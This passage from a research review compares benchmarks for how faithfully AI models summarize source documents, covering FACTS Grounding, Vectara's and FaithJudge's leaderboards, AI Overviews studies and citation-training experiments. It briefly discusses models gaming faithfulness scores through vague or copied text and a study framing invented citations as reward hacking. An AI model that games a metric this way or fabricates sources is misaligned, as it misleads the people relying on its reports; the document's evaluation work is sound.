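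The second rule stops models from scoring well by writing as little as possible. In one example, a user asks for the main reasons a company's revenue fell in the third quarter, and the response is "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue." The document supports this response, but the response fails because it gives no reasons. The vague sentence "Some patients on the drug reported less pain" would also fail if the user had asked for the trial's results.

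In December 2025, Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues published a second version in *The FACTS Leaderboard*. They kept the examples but replaced the three original judges with Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, which matched human ratings somewhat better. These are some of the scores from that month.

| Model | Responses that passed |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9% |
| GPT-5 | 69.6% |
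| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.1% |
| Grok 4 | 54.7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 45.6% |
| o3 | 36.2% |
| o4 mini | 29.3% |

The margin of error is two to three points, so second, third and fourth place are effectively tied. All four leading models come from the two companies whose models served as judges, and models tend to rate their own output higher. Bias towards a judge's own company can't be the main explanation for the ranking, though, because OpenAI's o3 and o4 mini came last.

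Newer models didn't always do better. GPT-5.1 scored almost 20 points below GPT-5, and Gemini 3 Pro scored five points below Gemini 2.5 Pro. Faithfulness was also a separate ability from factuality in these results. On a companion test that models answer from memory, o3 got 57% of questions right and Gemini 2.5 Flash only 31%, but Flash passed the grounding test almost twice as often.

By March 2026, GPT-5.2 led the grounding leaderboard with 76.2%, according to Doroshenko, who writes a newsletter on AI evaluations. That is two points above the best score in December, a difference about as large as the margin of error.

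Scores from the two versions can't be compared directly. Google DeepMind reported a top score of 83.6% when it launched the first version. LLM Stats' *FACTS Grounding*, a page that collects published scores, lists 87.8% for a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro and 85.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, apparently from the original judges. Flash's score therefore seems to have dropped by about 15 points when the judges changed, although the documents and requests stayed the same. A chart combining the old and new scores would wrongly suggest that the best models had become much worse.

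### Vectara's leaderboard

Vectara, which has ranked models since 2023, replaced its test in late 2025 because the leading models' scores had bunched together. The old test had about 1,000 articles with a median length of around 217 words. The new one has over 7,700, some as long as 32,000 tokens, on subjects including law, medicine, finance and sports. About half are simple texts, such as a news article on panic attacks. The others are more complex, such as a technical manual on how a processor starts up.

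The model has to summarize each article in no more than 20% of the article's length. The prompt restricts it to the information in the passage and includes the instructions "Do not infer. Do not use your internal knowledge." Vectara's own checker, HHEM, then scores each summary from 0 to 1, and any score below 0.5 counts as a hallucination. Declining to summarize an article doesn't raise a model's hallucination rate, but Vectara separately reports how often each model answers. Its list of the 25 best models includes only those that answered at least 95% of the time.

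Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model, ranked first with a hallucination rate of 3.3%. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1 all had rates above 10%. Gemini 3 Pro, which had just come out, ranked outside the top 25, at 13.6%. Models hallucinated more on complex articles than on simple ones, and generally more on longer articles than on shorter ones.

With over 7,700 articles, the margin of error is small, about 0.7 percentage points for a rate of 10%. Mistakes by HHEM are a bigger concern, because a larger test wouldn't reduce them. Vectara also sells HHEM and a program that corrects hallucinations, so it has a commercial interest in showing that the problem persists. The announcement of the new leaderboard ends by recommending both products. Other researchers can't repeat the test exactly, because the articles are private.

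### FaithJudge

Vectara's own researchers have questioned how well HHEM ranks models. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) compares rankings of the ten models in FaithBench, whose errors people had marked by hand. Of the 45 possible pairs of models, the older Vectara leaderboard, which used a public version of HHEM, put 16 in the opposite order from the human labels. The paper's new method, FaithJudge, reversed six.

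FaithJudge is an LLM judge that checks a summary with the help of errors people have marked in other models' summaries of the same article. Its prompt contains those summaries, the marked errors, the matching source passages and a label for how serious each error is. If people had already marked "vomiting" as an error in one summary of the drug trial and pointed to S5, the judge would have that example in its prompt for the next summary and could check for the same mistake.

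Tamber and colleagues tested FaithJudge on FaithBench by showing the judge nine annotated summaries of an article and asking about the tenth. With OpenAI's o3-mini as the judge, balanced accuracy was 84%, compared with 69% for the best of the ordinary methods. The comparison puts some of those methods at a disadvantage, because FaithBench was built from articles on which existing checkers disagreed. FaithJudge flagged 322 of the 396 summaries with clearly unwanted errors, missing about one in five, and wrongly flagged 27 of the 203 clean ones. It also flagged noticeably fewer summaries from some models than people had.

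However, people must first annotate several summaries of every article, which limits FaithJudge to existing annotated collections. Its leaderboard uses the 75 articles in FaithBench and up to 150 sources for each of three tasks in RAGTruth, another annotated collection. The tasks are summarizing, answering questions and describing a business from structured data.

*EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) reports hallucination rates of 6.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 6.7% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11.9% for GPT-4.1, 16.1% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 20.7% for Qwen2.5-72B. These rates are probably higher than they would be for ordinary documents, because Tamber and colleagues kept only RAGTruth sources for which at least one annotated response contained a hallucination.

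### Why the rankings disagree

The table compares the share of responses that failed in each test.

| Model | FACTS Grounding, second version | Vectara, late 2025 | FaithJudge, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25.8% | – | 6.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.1% | – | 6.3% |
| GPT-5 | 30.4% | above 10% | – |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31.0% | 13.6% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 38.2% | above 10% | – |
| Grok 4 | 45.3% | above 10% | – |
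| GPT-4.1 | 54.4% | – | 11.9% |

FACTS and FaithJudge both use large models as judges, and they agree reasonably well on the three models they share. Both put the two Gemini models well ahead of GPT-4.1. FACTS and Vectara's main leaderboard disagree much more. Gemini 3 Pro ranks fourth on FACTS but outside the top 25 on Vectara's leaderboard.

This is partly because the tests reward different behaviour. Vectara sets a maximum length for each summary but no minimum amount of detail, so a short summary that stays close to the article's wording is a safe choice. Tamber and colleagues acknowledge that a model could avoid all hallucinations by copying from the article. On FACTS, a response fails if it avoids errors by leaving out details the user asked for. A cautious small model can therefore do very well on Vectara's test without being the best choice for a detailed report.

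Vectara's instruction not to infer may also put reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, at a disadvantage. Vectara notes that several of the best known had rates above 10%. The 55% figure in the drug-trial summary is a correct inference, but it breaks that instruction, and a small checker may not find it in the text. Nobody seems to have measured how many flagged summaries contain correct inferences like this one, so a high rate could reflect either more invention or more interpretation.

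The leaderboards also use different checkers: Vectara's uses a single trained program for every case, while FACTS averages the scores from two large models. Gemini 2.5 Flash's score dropped between the two versions of FACTS, which suggests that the choice of checker alone can change a result by about 15 points, more than the gap between first and sixth place in December 2025.

Vectara's test is closer to what a company needs if it wants short digests, and FACTS is closer if it wants long answers to specific requests. Neither score replaces a test on the company's own documents.

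### Summaries in search results

Leaderboards test models on prepared documents, but most people encounter grounded summaries in products. Google's AI Overviews, for example, appear above the ordinary search results and link to web pages. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) found that nearly one claim in nine was unsupported. The cited pages were mostly credible, so citing a good source did not ensure that the claim came from it. The study concludes that the system performs better than its critics often say but worse than Google's public statements suggest.

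An October 2026 study, *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), looked at AI Overviews for medical questions. It split them into 24,060 statements and used a trained checker called HallOumi to compare the statements with the pages they cited. Each statement got one of four verdicts:

- *supported* if a cited page backed it;
- *unsupported* if the researchers could read all the cited pages and none backed it;
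- *indeterminate* if the readable pages didn't back it but at least one other cited page was unavailable;
- *uncited* if Google had attached no citation.

In one case, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head. The Overview included advice to keep the child awake, but none of the cited pages did. Both the checker and the human coders marked the advice as unsupported. It might appear on some other website, but a parent who followed the links would not find it.

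Only 12,175 of the statements, or 51%, could be scored against a cited source. The study calculates its grounding rate from those statements and reports uncited factual statements separately. This is reasonable, but even a high grounding rate would cover only about half of what the Overviews contained. Someone comparing two products would need both figures, because a product could raise its grounding rate by citing sources only for its safest statements.

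### Why long summaries fail more often

The rate of one claim in nine can't be compared directly with the failure rates on FACTS, which are per response rather than per claim. If each claim in a summary is supported with probability *p*, and errors are independent, the probability that all *n* claims are supported is *p*ⁿ. The table gives this probability for three values of *p*.

| Claims with support | 10 claims | 25 claims | 50 claims |
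|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 28% | 8% |
| 98% | 82% | 60% | 36% |
| 99.6% | 96% | 90% | 82% |

The 98% row extends the earlier example of all-or-nothing scoring. The model's error rate is 2% per claim whether the summary has ten claims or fifty, but the longer summary has more chances to include a mistake. To make the longer summary as likely to be free of mistakes as the shorter one, the model would have to cut its error rate per claim from 2% to 0.4%.

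The same formula can estimate the error rate per claim from the share of responses that pass. GPT-5 passed 69.6% of the time on FACTS. If its responses had 20 claims each and failed only because of unsupported claims, about 1.8% of its claims would be unsupported, since 0.982²⁰ is roughly 0.70. At the AI Overviews rate of one unsupported claim in nine, a summary with only five claims would be fully supported just 55% of the time. The gap between the two systems may therefore be much wider than the headline rates suggest, with AI Overviews doing worse rather than better. Part of the gap could come from the task, because an AI Overview has to combine several web pages, while a FACTS response draws on one supplied document or set of reviews.

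Errors are probably not independent. A model that misreads a table in the source may get five claims wrong at once, and some documents are harder than others. Suppose the error rate is still 2% overall, but all the errors are in one fifth of the summaries, where 10% of the claims are wrong. The share of fifty-claim summaries that are fully supported is then about 80% instead of 36%. For ten-claim summaries, it is 87% instead of 82%. Length matters much less when errors cluster, so the table shows that long summaries are riskier but may not predict how many will contain errors.

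This arithmetic also makes Vectara's finding on long articles harder to interpret. Since a summary can be up to 20% as long as its article, a 500-word article allows 100 words and a 10,000-word article allows 2,000. If models write longer summaries of longer articles, the share of summaries with at least one error will tend to rise even if the models handle long sources as well as short ones. To find out whether long sources themselves cause errors, researchers have to vary source length while keeping summary length the same.

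### Source length and summary length apart

In a small-scale study, *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation*, Yang, Yoon and colleagues (2025) had four models summarize documents of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. The documents were Wikipedia articles, scientific papers from arXiv and PubMed, and US government reports. The models were Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4o mini, all small even in 2025. For each source length, they wrote a short summary of 100 to 200 words and a long one of up to 30% of the source's length, or 200 to 250 words for the shortest sources and 1,600 to 2,000 for the longest.

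The length of the source made little difference. In the short summaries, faithfulness fell towards the end for every model except Mistral, and the fall was similar whether the source had 1,000 tokens or 8,000. Yang and colleagues also had GPT-4 score Llama's long summaries of Wikipedia articles as a whole. The scores ranged from 79% to 87%, with no clear trend as both the sources and the summaries became about eight times as long. The average quality of a sentence therefore seems to have stayed much the same, as the arithmetic above assumes. These results may not hold for very long reports, because 8,000 tokens is only a quarter of the maximum source length on FACTS.

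A sentence's position in the summary mattered more. Yang and colleagues split each summary into claims and, as in SummaC, gave each claim its highest entailment score with any source sentence. They then divided each summary into five equal parts and averaged the scores in each part. The table gives results for long summaries of Wikipedia articles. The last column is the average of the first four parts minus the last part, in percentage points.

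| Model and source length | First fifth | Second | Third | Fourth | Last fifth | Drop at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1,000 tokens | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 3.3 |
| Llama, 3,000 tokens | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.58 | 11.8 |
| Llama, 8,000 tokens | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.61 | 10.8 |
| Mistral, 1,000 tokens | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.0 |
| Mistral, 7,000 tokens | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.85 | −2.3 |
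| Mistral, 8,000 tokens | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 5.5 |

The last fifth of Llama's summaries scored worst, or tied for worst, at every source length from 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. When Llama summarized an 8,000-token source in 45 sentences, the score at the end fell below 0.6 for Wikipedia articles and below 0.5 for PubMed papers. Mistral's summaries had no consistent pattern, but the first fifth was often the weakest.

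Like SummaC, the method gives low scores to claims that combine evidence from several places. Long summaries often close with general statements of this kind, which could account for part of the drop. The scores therefore don't mean that 40% of the claims near the end were invented.

Yang and colleagues tested a related explanation, that summaries naturally have weaker support towards the end. They compared human-written summaries of CNN and Daily Mail stories with Llama's summaries. The scores of the human summaries dipped in the middle and recovered, while Llama's fell below 0.6 in the final part, so the decline doesn't occur in every summary. But people who summarize news stories may be less likely than a model to end with a general conclusion, so the comparison doesn't entirely rule out an effect of the scoring method.

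Their preferred explanation is that models attend less to the source and more to their own text as they write. They measured this with *attention weights*, the numbers that determine how strongly each earlier token influences the next one, and found the shift in most of the models. In Llama, the measured weights were nearly four times as high for the last sentence as for the first and middle ones, while in Mistral they were similar for all three. This fits the difference in faithfulness between the two models, but it is only a correlation. Some shift is also unavoidable because the model has more of the summary to attend to near the end.

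### Reducing errors at the end

Yang and colleagues also tried four remedies on Llama's long summaries of 7,000-token Wikipedia articles.

| Method | Average of the five parts | Last fifth | Drop at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Llama | 0.72 | 0.64 | 10.3 |
| Summarize in chunks, then merge | 0.77 | 0.75 | 2.0 |
| Attend to only part of the input (MInference) | 0.75 | 0.69 | 7.0 |
| Train on long outputs (LongWriter) | 0.75 | 0.70 | 6.5 |
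| Favour the source when choosing words (AdaCAD) | 0.77 | 0.64 | 15.8 |

Summarizing in chunks nearly removed the drop, because each partial summary is short and the model never gets far from the source material. AdaCAD had the largest drop of all, but its average score matched that of the chunked summaries (0.766). It improved the first four parts of the summary and left the last unchanged, which widened the drop without making any part worse.

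Small differences in the table may be due to chance. With sources of this length, ordinary Llama dropped 7.5 points in the main experiment and 10.3 in this one. The gains from MInference and LongWriter are not much larger than the gap between those two runs. Chunking made a clearer difference, but Ou and Lapata's warning about merging applies here too, since an error in a partial summary can pass into the final one.

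### The middle of a long source

Position within the source can matter too. Models tend to use material in the middle of a long input less well than material at either end, which researchers call "lost in the middle". Wan and colleagues found that models summarized the beginning and end of long inputs more faithfully than the middle, and that the summaries were less faithful when the important documents were in the middle.

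This problem differs from the one Yang and colleagues describe. A summary often follows the order of its source, so its last part would usually cover the end of the document, which models handle relatively well. If errors still increase there, the length of what the model has written is a more likely cause than where its material came from. To catch these late errors, a reader with time to check only ten claims in a long summary could take several from the final paragraphs, where small models, at least, made more errors. Neglect of the middle can also lead a model to leave things out, and to find those gaps the reader has to check whether the main points from the middle of the document appear in the summary.

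## Does grounding make long summaries more accurate, and does it cost detail?

Requiring a model to back every claim with a passage from the source might make its summaries more accurate but less informative, because the model could copy sentences or write vague ones that are hard to get wrong. The requirement might instead add detail, because a model that searches for passages to cite may find names and figures it would otherwise have skipped.

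The published results are mixed. Some models wrote worse summaries when told to cite, while models trained to cite have mostly written fuller summaries with no loss of accuracy. But few experiments change only the citations and measure accuracy and detail separately.

### Why accuracy alone cannot settle it

The source supports every claim in these three summaries of the drug trial, counting each of its six sentences as one fact.

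| Summary | Claims supported | Facts conveyed |
|---|---|---|
| A clinic tested a new drug against a placebo. | 100% | 1 of 6 |
| The clinic enrolled 120 patients. Two patients on the drug left because of nausea. | 100% | 2 of 6 |
| Of sixty patients on a new drug, 33 reported less pain after eight weeks, against 24 of sixty on a placebo, a difference that may be due to chance. | 100% | 3 of 6 |

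The first summary is vague, and the second is specific but leaves out the result, so coverage and specificity also have to be measured separately. If the third summary added that two patients left because of vomiting, it would be less accurate than the first but still far more useful. FACTS Grounding fails responses that are too vague, so it doesn't reward summaries like the first, but most faithfulness tests have no such rule.

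Length affects coverage and the chance of an error, so a fair test of citing would keep the model and source the same and measure accuracy, coverage, specificity and length.

### A model trained to cite

*sui-1* (Droste, Harries and colleagues, 2026) reports the result that looks most favorable to citing. Its model, also called sui-1, has 24 billion parameters. Before the model reads a document, software labels each sentence with an eight-character code computed from the sentence's text. The model puts the code of the supporting sentence after each claim.

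To make training examples, the researchers had a closed commercial model summarize German parliamentary papers, web pages and Wikipedia articles under 16 to 18 rules about citation and structure. They removed summaries that cited codes that weren't in the source, bunched their citations together or left long stretches uncited. Another check penalized generic filler. About a tenth of the examples asked for something that wasn't in the document, such as a trade agreement's effect on car emissions. The researchers trained Mistral-Small-3.2 on the final set of 22,152 examples, 74% of them in German.

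They set aside 225 documents for testing. An LLM judge answered five yes/no questions about each summary: whether it avoided unsupported facts, covered the main points, made specific claims, kept to the format and followed any special instruction. The table gives the share of summaries that passed.

| Model | Accuracy | Coverage | Specificity | Format | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed reference model | 0.958 | 0.705 | 0.989 | 0.926 | 0.874 |
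| sui-1 | 0.905 | 0.600 | 0.979 | 0.895 | 0.832 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.916 | 0.368 | 0.916 | 0.147 | 0.432 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.905 | 0.221 | 0.916 | 0.179 | 0.379 |
| Mistral-Small (base model) | 0.905 | 0.126 | 0.937 | 0.137 | 0.389 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.811 | 0.042 | 0.674 | 0.411 | 0.200 |

Compared with its base model, sui-1 was equally accurate and covered the main points almost five times as often. The scores probably come from fewer than 225 documents, because no whole number out of 225 gives 0.905, while every score in the table fits a total of 95. With 95 documents, 57 of sui-1's summaries and 12 of the base model's would have passed on coverage, a difference far too large to be chance. On specificity the numbers would be 93 and 89, which could easily be chance.

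Despite the equal accuracy scores, a smaller share of sui-1's claims may be unsupported, since a single unsupported fact fails a summary of any length. Suppose the base model's summaries had 10 claims each and sui-1's had 30, with independent errors. A pass rate of 90.5% for both would then mean that about 1% of the base model's claims were unsupported, compared with 0.3% of sui-1's. These claim counts are only illustrative, because the paper doesn't give the lengths of the summaries.

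Vagueness didn't protect the other models either. Llama-3.3-70B had the lowest scores for coverage and specificity, and it was also the least accurate.

Droste and colleagues illustrate the difference with two summaries of a budget document. The base model's summary mentioned "several important points regarding fiscal policy", while sui-1's gave a 12% increase in infrastructure spending. Such a vague summary can't be typical of the base model, though, because the judge accepted 94% of that model's summaries as specific.

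These results don't show that citing made sui-1's summaries fuller. Its training examples came from a stronger model and had been screened for filler, so a model trained on them could learn to cover the main points even without the citation codes. Training Mistral-Small on the same summaries without the codes would test this.

The base model is also a poor stand-in for a model that doesn't cite. It seems to have received the same citation rules as sui-1, and it usually broke them. Those rules may have caused some of its low coverage, and it might have covered more if asked for a plain summary. The developers ran the test themselves, with one automated judge and mostly German sources. None of the five questions was about whether a cited sentence supports its claim, so the scores don't measure citation quality.

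### The same model with and without citations

The LongCite experiment on government reports, described earlier, comes closer to a fair test because it gave the same models the same documents with and without a requirement to cite. With the requirement, correctness fell by more than 12 points for GPT-4o and the ordinary Llama model but by less than two for Claude 3 Sonnet, and training Llama to cite removed the loss. The loss therefore seems to come largely from a lack of training in citing, and it may be smaller for current models.

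Wang and colleagues, who used the same benchmark in their study of citation size, describe the correctness score as a judgement of whether the whole answer means the same as a reference answer. A summary could lose points for a wrong or missing figure or a vague phrase, so we can't tell from the score what the summaries lost.

In two other experiments, changing how models cited made little difference to their answers. A larger effect would be expected if citing made models more cautious. Wang and colleagues compared the finest cited units with the unit size that gave the best citations. Depending on the model, citation quality was 18% to 59% higher at the best size, while overall correctness changed by between −2.3% and +4.4%. *MMLongCite* (2025), a benchmark for models that read images as well as text, varied the maximum number of citations per sentence from one to ten. Correctness stayed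 within 0.82 percentage points of its level at the usual maximum of three. Every sentence still needed at least one citation, so this experiment can't show what happens without that requirement.

*Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (2026) compares answers with and without citations on three question sets, and concludes that citing helps most with short, verifiable answers and less with long free-form ones. Citations may therefore help less with long summaries too, although answering a question is a different task. The study also shows how a citation requirement can remove detail without making a model more cautious. Two of its methods reject output with invalid citations and try again up to three times. If every attempt fails, the system replies that it cannot answer from the documents, so a correct answer would be lost if its citation was badly formed.

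A requirement to cite may also change how much a model writes. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) has a design that deals with this, though it studies invented academic references, not summaries. Each model answers every question under four prompts:

1. The question alone.
2. A request for at least two academic citations.
3. The same request, with a note that admitting uncertainty is better than guessing.
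4. A request for a thorough answer about as long as the second prompt would produce, with no mention of citations or sources.

Comparing the second prompt with the fourth separates the effect of citing from the effect of writing more. Researchers could also use the same four prompts to summarize a known document, then count the supported claims, main points and specific details in each version.

Comparisons between different companies' models are much weaker evidence. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) tested research agents, which search the web and write reports. GPT-5 Mini produced the most citations (1,272), and between 39% and 59% of the OpenAI models' cited facts passed a check, compared with 77% for Claude Opus 4.5. The paper describes this as a fundamental trade-off between thoroughness and reliability, and suggests that a model with more passages to combine is more likely to mix them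 up. That may be right, but the models differ in many other ways. The Claude models also completed only 83% to 97% of the tasks, while the OpenAI models completed all of them, so the Claude scores may exclude some of the harder tasks. Testing the explanation would require varying the number of citations a single model produces.

### Quoting first and then summarizing

Wright, Mujahid and colleagues (2025) evaluated both summaries and citations in *Unstructured Evidence Attribution for Long Context Query Focused Summarization*. Their models answer a request about a long document by first copying out passages of any length as evidence, then writing a summary that cites them.

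A model that can choose the length of its citations can quote a phrase or several sentences, as the claim requires. In one example, a model limited to single sentences claimed that a legend was a cautionary tale but cited a line about "drunken space men" telling it, which hardly supported the claim. A model free to choose the length cited two sentences on why the ship in the story can never go home.

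The researchers also trained models on 11,309 artificial examples, each with a document, a question, a summary and its evidence. Generating them cost about $200. They then compared five models in four settings:

- citing passages of a fixed size, without training;
- quoting passages of any length, without training;
- quoting passages of any length, after training;
- the same, after training on documents with their sections shuffled.

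The tests used science-fiction stories, legal documents, research papers, and artificial collections of news and conversations averaging 93,000 tokens. An LLM judge, DeepSeek-V3, scored each summary from 1 to 5 for relevance (how well it covered the main points without padding) and consistency (how well it avoided factual errors). The table leaves out the shuffled setting, which gave similar results.

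| Model | Relevance: fixed size | Any length | Any length, trained | Consistency: fixed size | Any length | Any length, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 3.02 | 2.97 | 3.15 | 2.76 | 2.79 | 3.06 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.76 | 4.09 | 4.17 | 3.81 | 4.29 | 4.13 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.42 | 4.45 | 4.62 | 4.54 | 4.62 | 4.67 |
| Mistral Nemo | 3.77 | 3.72 | 4.16 | 3.96 | 3.93 | 4.27 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 4.26 | 4.30 | 4.48 | 4.46 | 4.53 | 4.66 |

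Training raised both relevance and consistency scores for four of the five models. The exception was Llama 3.2 3B, whose relevance rose a little while its consistency fell from 4.29 to 4.13. On the whole, these models became more accurate without covering less. Without training, allowing quotes of any length clearly affected only Llama 3.2 3B.

Training improved the citations more than the summaries. Untrained models often misquoted the source. GPT-4o mini reproduced only 11% of its evidence exactly, although at least half of the passage matched the source in 96% of cases. Training raised exact copying from 5% to 82% for Mistral Nemo and from 44% to 78% for Llama 3.1 8B. A system that shows readers these quotations would still need a text search to find the ones that don't match the source exactly.

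An average over four collections can also hide losses on one of them. Wright and colleagues gave separate scores for each collection in an earlier version of the paper, which used GPT-4o mini as the judge. After training, Llama 3.1 8B's relevance score rose from 4.18 to 4.64 on research papers. On legal documents, its relevance fell from 4.64 to 4.53 and its consistency from 4.52 to 4.44. Mixtral improved on both collections. Anyone who summarizes contracts or judgments would want to test a model on such documents first.

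As with sui-1, training taught the models to summarize as well as to cite, and all four settings required citations. Better citations tended to accompany better summaries, but the correlation was modest, at about 0.35, and an easy document could raise both scores. Wright and colleagues suggest that choosing the evidence first helps a model pick out what matters. This fits the second expectation, that searching for passages brings out more details, but neither of their scores measures specificity directly.

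### Support from the wrong passages

A summary can also go wrong by including too much. If the drug trial's file contained an outdated interim report that listed an enrolment of 40, a summary could cite a real passage and still mislead the reader by giving 40 as the final figure.

*GaRAGe* (Sorodoc, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that can detect this. It has 2,366 questions and over 35,000 passages from the web and from private collections such as company emails. Professional annotators labelled each passage as answering the question, related, outdated, of unknown value or irrelevant, and wrote reference answers averaging 192 words.

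GPT-4o judged whether each response dealt with the request without major problems compared with the human answer. It then checked whether every sentence had support, first from any of the passages and then from the relevant ones alone. These are the results for five of the eleven models, all from 2024.

| Model | Dealt with the request | Supported by any passage | Supported by relevant passages | Passed both the first and third tests |
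|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92% | 63% | 56% | 53% |
| Nova Micro | 91% | 49% | 40% | 37% |
| Nova Pro | 88% | 74% | 68% | 61% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86% | 68% | 52% | 49% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 85% | 81% | 68% | 59% |

An ordinary faithfulness test would have used only the second column. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 17 points lower when only relevant passages counted, so about one in six of its responses needed outdated or irrelevant material to be fully supported. Sorodoc and colleagues call this over-summarizing, because the models condensed whatever they received without first selecting what belonged in the answer.

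There seems to be a trade-off between usefulness and accuracy in some models, but not all. GPT-4o and Nova Micro dealt with requests most often, but their answers had less support than Gemini's. Claude 3.5 Haiku had the lowest score for dealing with requests (79%), and only 52% of its responses had full support.

The models showed little sign of excessive caution. For 427 questions, the correct response was to say that the passages didn't contain enough for a good answer. GPT-4o did this most often, for 31% of those questions. No model refused more than 3.3% of the questions it could have answered. The models were much more likely to answer without enough support than to refuse unnecessarily, although they may have been vague in ways that a count of refusals would miss.

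Nova Pro's score in the last column was 75% when more than two thirds of the passages were relevant, but only 44% when fewer than one third were. Removing irrelevant passages before the model writes may help more than asking for stricter citations afterwards. However, the study had no version without citations, and its judge was also one of the models being tested. A model summarizing a single report also has less irrelevant material to choose from than one working from a collection of search results.

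### Comparing systems that copy equally

A system can become more faithful just by copying more of its source. In Pham and colleagues' human labels, 12.2% of the sentences models wrote themselves were unsupported, compared with 1.9% of copied sentences. At those rates, a system that went from copying 30% of its sentences to copying 60% would cut its share of unsupported sentences from 9.1% to 6.0% without getting any better at rewording a source.

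Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021), in *Faithful or Extractive?*, worked out how to take this into account. They measured copying as the share of a summary's words that also occur in the article. (They call this share "coverage", which has nothing to do with covering the main points.) Their method has four steps:

1. Sort the training examples into four groups, from those whose human-written summaries copy least to those that copy most.
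2. Train the same model separately on each group, with no special effort to make it faithful.
3. Have people judge the summaries from all four models, and draw a curve of faithfulness against copying.
4. Place any new system on the same chart. It has improved on the ordinary approach only if it lies above the curve at its own level of copying.

On Gigaword, a collection of news headlines, the four models copied 50%, 61%, 74% and 87% of their words, and people judged 72%, 80%, 87% and 89% of their output faithful. Copying alone therefore accounted for a 17-point rise in faithfulness.

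Ladhak and colleagues then tested two published methods for making summaries more faithful. Loss Truncation drops the training examples that a model predicts least well, and DAE trains it only on words that a checker labels as factual. They also built their own system, which gets one headline from each of the four models and picks the one that copies least among those a checker accepts. The expected values below come from straight lines between the four points on the curve.

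| System | Words copied | Judged faithful | Expected at that level of copying | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained on all the examples | 76.1% | 83.3% | 87.1% | −3.8 |
| DAE | 78.2% | 86.3% | 87.5% | −1.2 |
| Loss Truncation | 79.6% | 87.2% | 87.8% | −0.6 |
| Pick from four | 64.6% | 84.2% | 81.7% | +2.5 |

Loss Truncation appears to gain almost four points in faithfulness over ordinary training, but a model that copied as much would have done about as well. DAE is slightly less faithful here than expected for the amount it copies, though it was more faithful than expected on a collection of how-to guides. The system that picks from four headlines is less faithful than either method, but more faithful than expected for a system that rewords so much. With only 200 articles per system, differences of one or two points may be due to chance.

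The models in this study are old and the headlines are short, but the same reasoning applies to newer systems and other cautious strategies. When a developer claims that a method is more faithful, a buyer can ask whether the summaries also copied more, covered less or became shorter. For this reason, Guan's tests of CAMS, which has an adjustable trade-off between coverage and faithfulness, compared systems at equal levels of coverage. The sui-1 results rule out lower coverage, since coverage rose while accuracy stayed the same. But they don't include a measure of copying, so they can't show whether sui-1 became better at rewording its sources or only at choosing which sentences to stay close to.

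Measuring how much a summary copies helps make comparisons fair, but it can't replace checking the claims. Katwe and colleagues flag a summary as high-risk if it introduces far more new wording than a human-written summary of the same article. On CNN and Daily Mail stories, this flagged 22 of 50 summaries by a model called Pegasus, but they didn't have people check the flagged summaries for errors. The correct figure of 55% in the drug-trial summary is also new wording, so it would count towards a flag just as "vomiting" would.

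A summary can reword its source without becoming less faithful. When Ladhak and colleagues used human judgements to choose among the four headlines, 98% of the chosen headlines were faithful, though they copied only 64% of their words from the source. At least one of the four was usually both faithful and reworded, and the hard part was recognizing it.

People also still write summaries that are both more faithful and more informative than those of models. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) compared human-written summaries with those of five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Annotators scored informativeness, faithfulness and coherence separately from 1 to 5, without knowing who wrote each summary. The human summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher on informativeness and faithfulness, although they were shorter relative to their sources.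 GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored higher only on coherence, by 0.13 to 0.25 points. A reader who judges summaries mainly by how smoothly they read could therefore prefer a less accurate and less informative one.

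## How far can the checks themselves be trusted?

Researchers usually validate a checker by comparing its verdicts with labels from people who have read the same summaries and sources. A checker that matches careless labels will look accurate, so the labels need checking too.

### Do people apply the strict rule?

By the usual definition, one unsupported sentence makes a whole summary unfaithful. Most collections have only one human label per summary, which doesn't show whether the labeler applied that rule. *Averaging Bias* (Zhang, Feng and Zhou, 2026) tested this with five open LLM judges on four benchmarks. The judges scored each sentence 1 if the source supported it and 0 if not. Taking the minimum of those scores applies the strict rule, while taking the mean gives partial credit.

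The researchers then measured how closely each result correlated with the human labels. The two correlations in the table are for the largest judge, Qwen3-32B.

| Benchmark | Minimum | Mean | Judges for which the mean did better | "Faithful" summaries that all five judges faulted | Flagged sentences confirmed as errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | 0.39 | 0.41 | 3 of 5 | 2% | 10 of 13 |
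| AggreFact-Other | 0.19 | 0.24 | 5 of 5 | 40% | 22 of 28 |
| DiverSumm | 0.40 | 0.41 | 3 of 5 | 7% | 5 of 10 |
| HaluEval | 0.39 | 0.47 | 5 of 5 | 14% | 24 of 27 |

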